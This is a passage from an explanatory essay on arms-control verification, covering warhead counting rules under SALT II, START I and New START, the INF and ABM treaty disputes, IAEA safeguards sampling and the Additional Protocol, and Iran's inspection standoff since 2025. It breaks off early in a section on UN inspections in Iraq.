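The treaty accepted any externally visible difference as a way to tell existing bombers without long-range cruise missiles from those with them. The US Air Force marked its missile-carrying B-52Gs with a curved fairing where the wing meets the fuselage. The fairing played no part in carrying missiles, so it reliably identified the missile carriers only as long as nobody put missiles on an unmarked aircraft.

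The two sides never agreed on a feature to use for the Soviet Backfire bomber. The Americans thought it could reach the United States, and the Soviet Union called it a medium-range aircraft. SALT II did not count it, but Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that production would not exceed 30 a year. The Americans were more likely to be able to estimate a factory's output than to settle the dispute over range.

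### Warheads that existed only on paper

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, although nobody would count them all. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary, a "warhead" in the treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object. The treaty doesn't define "strategic offensive arms" because the two sides could not agree on a definition, so they listed the types of weapon they meant.

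To calculate the other side's warhead total, each side counted its launchers and assumed that each one held a missile. It then multiplied the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads the treaty attributed to that type. For existing missiles, the two governments wrote the attributed numbers into a shared database. For a new type, the number was the most warheads the missile had released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test.

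A country could have exploited this by testing a large missile with very few warheads, so START I set a minimum warhead count for most new types. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. If a missile could lift 1,100 kg and its lightest warhead weighed 100 kg, it counted as carrying at least four. American experts thought that modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for warheads, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

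The rules undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads even if it could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8 even if it could carry 16. These reduced counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this type, so up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons went uncounted. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

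The table applies these rules to an invented force. The last column shows the rule in New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I.

| Invented force | Real load when armed | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 submarine missiles, attributed 8 warheads each, loaded with 4 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 20 bombers with 16 bombs each | 320 | 20 | 20 |
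| Total | 1,720 | 1,320 | 470 |

START I's counting rules overstate the missiles by 400 warheads and understate the bombers by 800. These errors partly cancel in the total, which makes the count look more accurate than it is. A government that moved warheads from missiles to bombers could deploy more warheads while its official count fell.

START I counted far more warheads than the United States had deployed. In July 2009 the United States reported over 5,900 warheads under the treaty, while the Pentagon put the number deployed below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The US Navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but their 96 old launch tubes still counted as deployed launchers, according to the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010). At eight warheads per missile,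 those tubes account for 768 of the excess warheads.

A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile type only if it made the change hard to reverse. The United States could reduce the count for its Minuteman III missiles only by destroying the platform that held the warheads and fitting a new one. The Soviet Union got its SS-N-18 submarine missile listed at three warheads instead of seven after assuring the United States that it had destroyed every seven-warhead front end.

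### What New START inspectors counted

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and for missiles this meant the number on board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a team of inspectors could visit a base ten times a year. After the hosts gave them a list of the warheads on each missile, the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Under START I, they had checked only that a missile did not carry more warheads than the number the treaty attributed to it.

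Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If the inspectors chose missiles at random from the whole force and the hosts had no time to remove the extra warheads, a year's ten inspections would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. Thirty inspections over three years would have had a 96% chance. If the country had overloaded only one missile in fifty, ten inspections would have had an 18% chance, but in a force of 450 that is nine missiles, and a few dozen extra warheads would hardly matter against 1,550.

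Inspectors also had to verify that an object was what the hosts claimed. They carried neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) explains.

To deter either side from hiding missiles, New START gave every missile and bomber a serial number and required both sides to report where each one was. A missile stored somewhere other than where the database listed it was therefore a violation, whatever its owner intended. Hidden missiles could still exist, but their owner had to keep them out of sight at every stage of their lives.

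The weak point was the bombers, because neither side kept nuclear weapons on them day to day and inspectors would have found none. The Congressional Research Service says the parties needed an arbitrary number and chose one warhead per bomber. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) therefore warned against reading the treaty's limit as the number of warheads a country could deploy. START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have had inspectors look at the weapons bombers were actually equipped to carry, according to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*.

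Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported that in the first data exchange under New START, the United States declared 1,800 warheads and Russia declared 1,537. The American figure was less than a third of the July 2009 figure, mostly because the counting rules had changed.

Critics also argued that the treaty might not cover missile launchers on trains, because it defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled and railway carriages are not self-propelled. Others replied that the treaty's broader definition of a missile launcher covered anything that could launch a missile. The argument stayed theoretical because Russia had closed its last missile-train base in 2007.

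### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It therefore banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 km. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Both missiles travelled by road in sealed canisters, and their first stages looked alike but were not interchangeable. The Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

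The treaty banned the SS-20 missile, not its warheads, but the warheads provided the most useful way to distinguish it from the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they emitted different patterns of fast neutrons, which pass through a canister wall. After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure these neutrons. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the only verification provision in the treaty that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

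The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark radiation readings from missiles of known type at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At a converted base, inspectors later measured radiation outside each canister. If the reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister; otherwise the missile passed. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, even if every reading had been normal.

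A margin as wide as 50% was acceptable because the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. They did not need to know the design of either warhead, which helps explain why the Soviet Union could accept the measurement.

An SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed under this method. The random opening guarded against this by giving inspectors a direct look at a missile. Americans also watched the gate of the factory at Votkinsk, where they could examine rail cars with a scanner called Cargoscan. In March 1990 a rail car carrying an intercontinental missile left the factory during a dispute over the monitoring, which Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

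By the end of May 1991, both countries had destroyed all the missiles they had declared under the treaty. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the permitted range. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

Other treaty terms never got a workable proxy, or got one too late. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Its negotiators feared that a country might quietly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down incoming warheads, so they prohibited testing anti-aircraft systems "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. The United States issued its own definition, which covered tests against targets that flew like long-range missiles, but that definition did not bind the Soviet Union.

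In 1973 and 1974 the Americans detected a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system operating during missile tests, and suspected that the Soviet Union was adapting the SA-5 to missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for range safety and instrumentation. The activity stopped soon after the United States complained in 1975, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a confidential clarification of the phrase. In 1997 they negotiated numerical limits on the speed and range of test targets, but these never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

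The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Soviet negotiators left such gaps deliberately, to suit weapons they were developing. That may be right in some cases, but the Americans also left terms open when it suited them. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 SIPRI book, points out that the arms treaties protected "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites, without defining them. The Americans did not want to reveal their more sensitive methods, and an incomplete list might have left the others unprotected.

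### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty handled radars better. A large early-warning radar can also help guide interceptors, so the treaty used a radar's location and orientation as a proxy for its purpose. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. There they could give warning but would be exposed to attack and badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

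In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation of the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The Americans said it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in the wrong direction for space tracking. Soviet officials also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain, which the United States defended as upgrades of older ones.

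American congressmen visited the unfinished radar site in 1987 and doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

The radar was probably meant for early warning, and building one station inland was cheaper than building on the remote north-eastern coast. If early warning was its purpose, the Soviet Union broke the rule on location without doing what the rule existed to prevent. A rule based only on purpose might have let it keep the radar, but the two sides could then have argued about purpose indefinitely. The dispute lasted six years mainly because the exemption for space tracking made the radar's purpose matter again.

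### Encryption that "impedes verification"

During a test flight, a missile transmits radio data about its performance, called telemetry. Other countries can intercept this data and use it to help estimate the missile's throw-weight. SALT II let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, except when denying the information "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Krass observes that the clause allowed both interception and encryption, but gave only a poorly defined test for which encryption was forbidden.

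The Soviet Union held that verification should collect only what a treaty required, but telemetry also helps an adversary estimate a missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. The Soviet Union also did not accept American listening posts in third countries as legitimate. It had begun encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, and in January 1984 President Reagan formally accused it of violating SALT II's ban on encryption that impeded verification. To prove that a particular signal was necessary for verification, the United States would have had to reveal what it could learn from other signals.

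SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and the United States said the Soviet SS-25 was a second. The Soviet Union called it a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. Which side was right depended partly on whether the SS-25's throw-weight differed from the SS-13's by more than 5%, and the best evidence for that was telemetry. Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, citing the SS-25 among other violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

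START I settled the matter by dropping the word "impedes". It banned encrypting telemetry or otherwise denying access to it, because the number of warheads attributed to a new missile depended on its flight tests. New START counted the warheads on board, which made telemetry much less necessary, so the two sides shared data from only five flights a year.

### Designing forces to fit the rule

START I's count was sometimes wrong by thousands of warheads, yet the treaty ran for its full 15 years, while SALT II's clause on telemetry caused a dispute almost at once. START I fared better because both governments had accepted its numbers in advance and could arrange their forces to fit them. The United States could remove empty silos from its count by blowing them up. Under New START, a country could exclude some of its bombers by converting them, giving them a visible distinguishing feature and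 keeping them at a separate base. Under SALT II, a Soviet engineer in 1980 had no similar way to be sure that the Americans would accept the design of a telemetry system.

Both halves of this condition matter. The Soviet Union could have built its radar on the coast, and because it had agreed to the rule on location, it could eventually say little in its defense. The two sides could not agree on a proxy for the Backfire, so they settled for a promise about production.

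Countries can design their forces to exploit a counting rule as well as to comply with it. Under the bomber discount, a cruise missile on an aircraft used up less of a country's treaty limit than a warhead on a missile. Negotiators could accept this because bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack, and because the two sides' uncounted loads were about equal. Neither reason would have applied if one side had found a cheap, fast weapon that the treaty didn't count.

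### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

Each country can still use its satellites and antennas to count silos, submarines and bombers, much as it did in the 1970s. But it no longer receives the other side's lists, serial numbers and notices of movement, and the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites no longer applies. Separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 require advance notice of long-range missile launches and major exercises, but these notices don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

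In September 2025 President Putin offered to stay within New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Without inspections, neither side could have checked such a promise directly. Putting eight warheads instead of four on each submarine missile in the hypothetical force above would add 400 warheads, but the submarines would look the same from space.

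## Nuclear safeguards: from measuring declared material to looking for undeclared activity

The missile treaties counted silos and bombers because nobody could count the warheads directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in Vienna in 1957, has an easier target to measure. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh and sample both and seal their containers, work the Agency calls safeguards.

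States without nuclear weapons promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, not to acquire them. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, each must also sign an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked whether the material a state had declared was still where it was supposed to be, which is narrower than checking whether the state was acquiring weapons.

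### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The Agency's basic task is the timely detection of any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, which is partly why 8 kg is more than the roughly 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. A skilled designer could manage with less, so 8 kg is a planning figure rather than a safe limit.

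The Agency also puts numbers on "timely" detection. It estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. The estimate is one to three weeks for pure uranium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested the weapon's other components. Inspectors should therefore check highly enriched uranium about once a month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

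The definition of diversion covers material that a state removes from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to make a weapon, and the state has to explain where the plutonium went.

Purpose still matters in one case. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, so a state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. It must first promise not to use the uranium in weapons and agree with the Agency on when safeguards will stop. While the fuel is at sea, the Agency depends largely on that promise.

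### Accounts, seals and cameras

Inspectors start from the operator's books. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what is there now. This works well for items such as fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count and identify individually.

Material accounting works less well in plants that handle plutonium or uranium as powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error. The difference between the books and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for, and it is almost never zero. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with measurement errors of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the annual balance alone could not reveal the loss of one. More frequent stocktaking helps detect a sudden theft, but it helps much less if someone takes a few grams a day.

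Seals and cameras make up for some of this. If an inspector measures and seals a container in January and finds the seal intact in June, she can assume nobody has opened it and doesn't need to measure it again. A camera above a spent fuel pond shows whether anyone has moved fuel since the last visit. The Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

A state that wants to cheat can attack each part of the system. The glossary lists falsified records, tampering with cameras, and dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. A state could also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at once.

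### How many containers to measure

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. To divert a significant quantity, the state must empty four of them and put something else inside. An inspector measures n containers chosen at random.

Write N for the total number of containers and d for the number the state has to falsify. The chance that a particular dummy escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. The Agency decides what chance of missing the diversion it can accept, which is written β, and sets the two equal. Solving for n gives:

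n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

For the store, N = 200 and d = 4. A 90% chance of detection means β = 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so the inspector has to measure 200 × 0.438, or about 88 containers. The formula gives a slight overestimate because it treats the four dummies as independent. An exact calculation gives 87.

| Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg | 200 containers | 2,000 containers |
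|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 876 |
| 50% | 32 | 319 |
| 20% | 11 | 109 |

The last column shows that the inspector's work grows in proportion to the store, because the violator needs a fixed amount of plutonium, which is a smaller share of a larger store. In the random checks in the opening section, the violator spoiled a fixed share of the containers, so the inspector's work did not depend on how many there were.

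The state could also take half the plutonium from each of eight containers. The inspector would then need to measure only about 50 containers, but her instrument would have to detect that half the plutonium was missing. If the state took a tenth from each of forty, measuring 12 would be enough if she could detect a 10% shortfall. A sensible plan therefore combines quick measurements of many containers with accurate measurements of a few.

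This is about the best that verification can do, because the proxy is close to the target property, inspectors can calculate the detection probability, and everyone has agreed on what counts as a significant loss. But the formula assumes that the inspector has a complete list of containers.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq had signed a safeguards agreement and declared a small amount of nuclear material, mostly fuel for research reactors. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared fuel in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had done some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered. Confirming that Iraq had given up all its weapons took far longer than discovering the programme.

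Iraq's declaration was correct in most of what it listed but far from complete, so better measurements of the declared material would not have revealed what was left out. Checking every declared fuel rod would have revealed any missing rod, but not enrichment in the building next door.

The Agency's legal mandate had always included checking that a state's declarations were complete, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But inspectors had concentrated on the declared material, partly because they had few rights of access anywhere else. They could ask for a special inspection of another site, but they needed a reason to suspect it.

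In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. The International Atomic Energy Agency's laboratory analysed samples from the plant and found signs of several batches, so the declaration had to be incomplete. In 1993 the Agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and North Korea refused.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the Agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. It started at once with measures that existing agreements allowed. Other measures needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state has to accept the protocol separately and can refuse.

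The protocol gives inspectors more information to compare. An ordinary safeguards agreement applies its full accounting procedures only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Under the protocol, a state also reports on its uranium mines, its stocks of less pure uranium, and certain waste that has left safeguards. It must also declare fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and the use of each building on a nuclear site. A false declaration therefore has to be consistent with many more records, so a state that hides an enrichment plant also has to hide where the uranium came from and who made the centrifuges.

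The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can normally visit a declared location with 24 hours' notice, or ask to see another building on a site they are already inspecting with two hours' notice. This would have closed the gap at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also visit other locations to take environmental samples, but they still need some idea of where to look.

Environmental sampling helps inspectors look for undeclared activity. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall or a machine, and a laboratory checks the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment changes the ratio of uranium isotopes, so a single particle can show that someone has handled uranium enriched far beyond the declared level. Cleaning up every such particle is very difficult.

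But a particle doesn't show who enriched the uranium. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan later supplied parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The sampling was still useful, because Iran had to explain where it had bought the parts.

### From "no indications" to "all nuclear material"

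If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the Agency can conclude that "all nuclear material" in the state "remains in peaceful activities". The Agency calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999, for one state.

To reach this conclusion, the Agency must have found no indications of diversion of declared material, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. It considers all the relevant information it has, including inspection results and the state's own reports. It offers "credible assurances" rather than absolute certainty.

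Finding no indications of secret activity does not prove that all material is in peaceful use. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how likely the Agency was to detect such activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 5% chance of running a secret programme and that the Agency has a 60% chance of detecting such a programme within a year. After a year without indications, the chance of a secret programme falls to about 2%. If the Agency has only a 20% chance of detecting it, the chance falls only to about 4%, so the lack of indications is weak evidence that no programme exists.

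An inspector can calculate the detection probability for the plutonium store, but nobody can calculate it for a secret site of unknown size and location. The broader conclusion is therefore a professional judgement, although it rests on much more evidence than the old checks on declared material did.

The Agency words its conclusions according to what it has checked. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, it concluded only that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful use. All three are generally believed to have nuclear weapons, so this conclusion can be true without covering the material that matters most. A reader who missed the qualification could easily think it meant that all nuclear material in these countries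 was in peaceful use.

### Why inspectors spent so much time in Canada, Germany and Japan

Between 1988 and 1995 the Agency developed its Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The Agency assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it based the schedule on the type and amount of nuclear material rather than on what else it knew about the state.

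Under the sampling formula, a country that stores 2,000 containers of plutonium needs about ten times as many measurements as one that stores 200 for the same chance of detection. A country with a large civil industry also has more plants, each with its own inspection goal. The Agency devoted much of its inspection effort, by most accounts more than half, to Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large industries and no nuclear weapons. Iraq received very little attention because it had declared so little material.

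The rule made some sense because Japan's plutonium would be extremely dangerous if someone diverted it, and treating every state alike spared the Agency from naming suspects. But the rule was based on how much declared material a state could divert, not how likely the state was to be building a weapon somewhere else. Raising the chance of detection at the 200-container store from 50% to 90% takes another 56 measurements, none of which would reveal an undeclared plant.

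The broader conclusion allowed the Agency to move some of this effort. Diverted spent fuel is much less useful to a state that has no secret plant to extract the plutonium, so the Agency can check spent fuel less often if it is reasonably confident that no such plant exists. Under "integrated safeguards", introduced in the early 2000s, the interval between these checks could rise from three months to a year. This removes up to three of the four routine visits a year at a typical power reactor, although inspectors replace some of them with random visits at short notice. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament initiative, reports that 69 states without nuclear weapons were under integrated safeguards at the end of 2021.

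Total verification effort probably fell by less than the number of visits, because the Agency also counts the work of analysts in Vienna, who have to re-examine the evidence for each state every year. Inspections also can't be cut as much at plants that handle plutonium powder, because the material could be used in a weapon within weeks.

### Planning inspections for each state

The Agency took this reasoning further with the state-level concept, a term it has used since its report for 2004. It considers each state's nuclear activities as a whole and makes a separate plan for each state, instead of adding up standard inspections for each plant.

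The planning begins with acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of metal for a weapon. For example, it might divert declared spent fuel, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden workshop. Another path might start with undeclared uranium and use no declared site. The analysts then decide what the Agency needs to detect on each path, how likely detection should be, and how soon it should come.

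A path with several steps gives the Agency several chances to detect it. If the Agency has a 20% chance of detecting the first step, 30% for the second and 10% for the third, and these chances are independent, the state has a 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or roughly 50%, chance of completing the path unnoticed. Three fairly weak measures can together be as effective as one strong measure. But a state that knows where the Agency is looking will choose the path where detection is least likely, so a 90% chance of detection at a plutonium store adds little if a hidden enrichment plant has only a 10% chance of being discovered.

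Analysts don't try to judge whether the state wants a bomb. They do consider six "state-specific factors":

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the Agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the Agency can use certain measures there, such as short-notice random inspections
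- how well the state cooperates, for example by reporting on time
- the Agency's past experience in the country

Russia and several other governments objected to this approach, most strongly between 2012 and 2014. They argued that it would let IAEA officials decide which states to trust, perhaps using intelligence from those states' rivals. Two countries with identical reactors could then be treated differently for political reasons. The old criteria might have wasted effort, but a government could work out from its plants how many inspections to expect.

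The IAEA replies that the list of six factors is exhaustive and that it assesses them objectively, from factual information. It told its member states in 2014 that the concept creates no new rights or obligations. It also consults the state, particularly about inspections on the ground.

This reply is convincing for some of the factors. Whether a state has signed the Additional Protocol or owns an enrichment plant is a matter of record. Cooperation is harder to assess. Analysts can count late reports, but someone still has to decide whether a dispute over access is an honest legal disagreement or obstruction. The plans are internal documents, so other governments can't easily check whether the Agency treats similar states alike. The Agency could answer part of the objection by publishing how it weighs the factors, but more detail would also help a state choose its path.

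Returning to uniform rules would still be unfair, because those rules heavily burden states with large civil industries, whatever their record. The Agency can't search every building in every country, so looking for undeclared activity requires some judgement.

### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025 the Agency had inspectors in Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The inspectors knew a lot about the declared uranium, but much less about what Iran might not have declared. Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

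Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025), a September agreement in Cairo allowed some inspections to resume, but only at undamaged facilities. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution on its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again.

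The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) covers a period in which the Agency inspected only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the power plant at Bushehr. The Agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The full 440.9 kg contains at most 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The Agency could not say how much uranium Iran still had, in what form, or where.

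By November little had changed. The Business Times reports that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, wrote that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Inspectors would normally check this material every month. They visited Bushehr again in September, but inspecting a nuclear power plant provides no information about uranium in a tunnel at Isfahan.

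Grossi also wrote that the Agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. In June he had said there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The uranium may well still be there, but the Agency has to rely on commercial satellite images to check. In February these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been there to repair the entrance or to remove the uranium.

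To resume their work, inspectors would have to find and measure everything again, because seals and cameras are useful only if the record is unbroken. Bombing may have destroyed some containers and buried others. If a tenth of the 60% uranium could not be recovered, up to 26 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, which is more than a significant quantity. The Agency might never be able to tell whether that uranium was in the rubble or in a secret store. The sampling formula would not help, because the inspectors would no longer know how many containers there should be.

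In 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the Agency has never inspected it. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. The Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility, whereas the older rule allowed it to wait until about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in 2021, although the Agency considers it binding.

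Full access to all 22 facilities could show what remains of the declared uranium, but the Agency says it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol.

The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami,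 said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran's security argument has some force. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report on where its nuclear material is, and that report would give attackers a list of targets if it leaked. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about inspectors in 1963, but its test sites were not being bombed. The Agency answers that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has promised that inspectors will protect confidential information and has proposed that they return gradually.

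A government would hide its uranium and say nothing whether it wanted to protect the uranium from bombing or use it in a weapon. Until inspectors find and measure the uranium, the Agency has little evidence with which to distinguish these motives.

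## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: trying to confirm that weapons no longer existed

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its banned weapons, but inspectors could not confirm it. They were still trying when an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The team that then searched the occupied country concluded that Iraq had destroyed almost all of its banned weapons in 1991.

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme had prompted the reform of safeguards, but inspectors found that programme easier to account for than the chemical and biological ones, according to the Arms Control Association.

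### A mandate with no finishing line

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to give up ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. It was given 15 days to declare what it had. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose.

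The Council's ban on Iraqi exports would end only "upon Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions". The resolution didn't specify what evidence would show this or how much doubt was acceptable. Any of the five permanent members could block an agreement, so in practice Iraq had to satisfy the most sceptical of them.

The missile rule was easier to apply because it set a numerical limit on range. In February 2003 experts concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown 183 km in a test, could exceed that limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had soon destroyed 16, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003).

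UNSCOM's inspections ended in December 1998. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council said it intended to suspend sanctions if Iraq "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days, including on its "key remaining disarmament tasks". The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* points out that the Council left both phrases to be defined later.

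The same resolution required each task to be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) interprets this as protecting Iraq from later changes to what it had to do, but admits that the requirement was hard to meet. UNMOVIC could usually describe an open issue precisely, but had much more trouble listing in advance everything that might settle it.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and 30 days to submit a complete declaration. False statements or omissions, together with any failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach". Inspectors returned that month after almost four years away. Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden since 1998, and the inspectors had to check this claim without any known stocks or weapons factories to start from.

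### Following the anthrax

UNSCOM's main method was the material balance, the same kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. Anything Iraq had made or imported counted as "unaccounted for" unless inspectors could establish that Iraq had used or destroyed it.

Unlike plutonium, anthrax bacteria reproduce, and a vial of them can grow into thousands of litres, so inspectors needed a proxy for production. UNSCOM used the amount of growth media (nutrients for bacteria) that Iraq had bought and the capacity of its fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria multiply.

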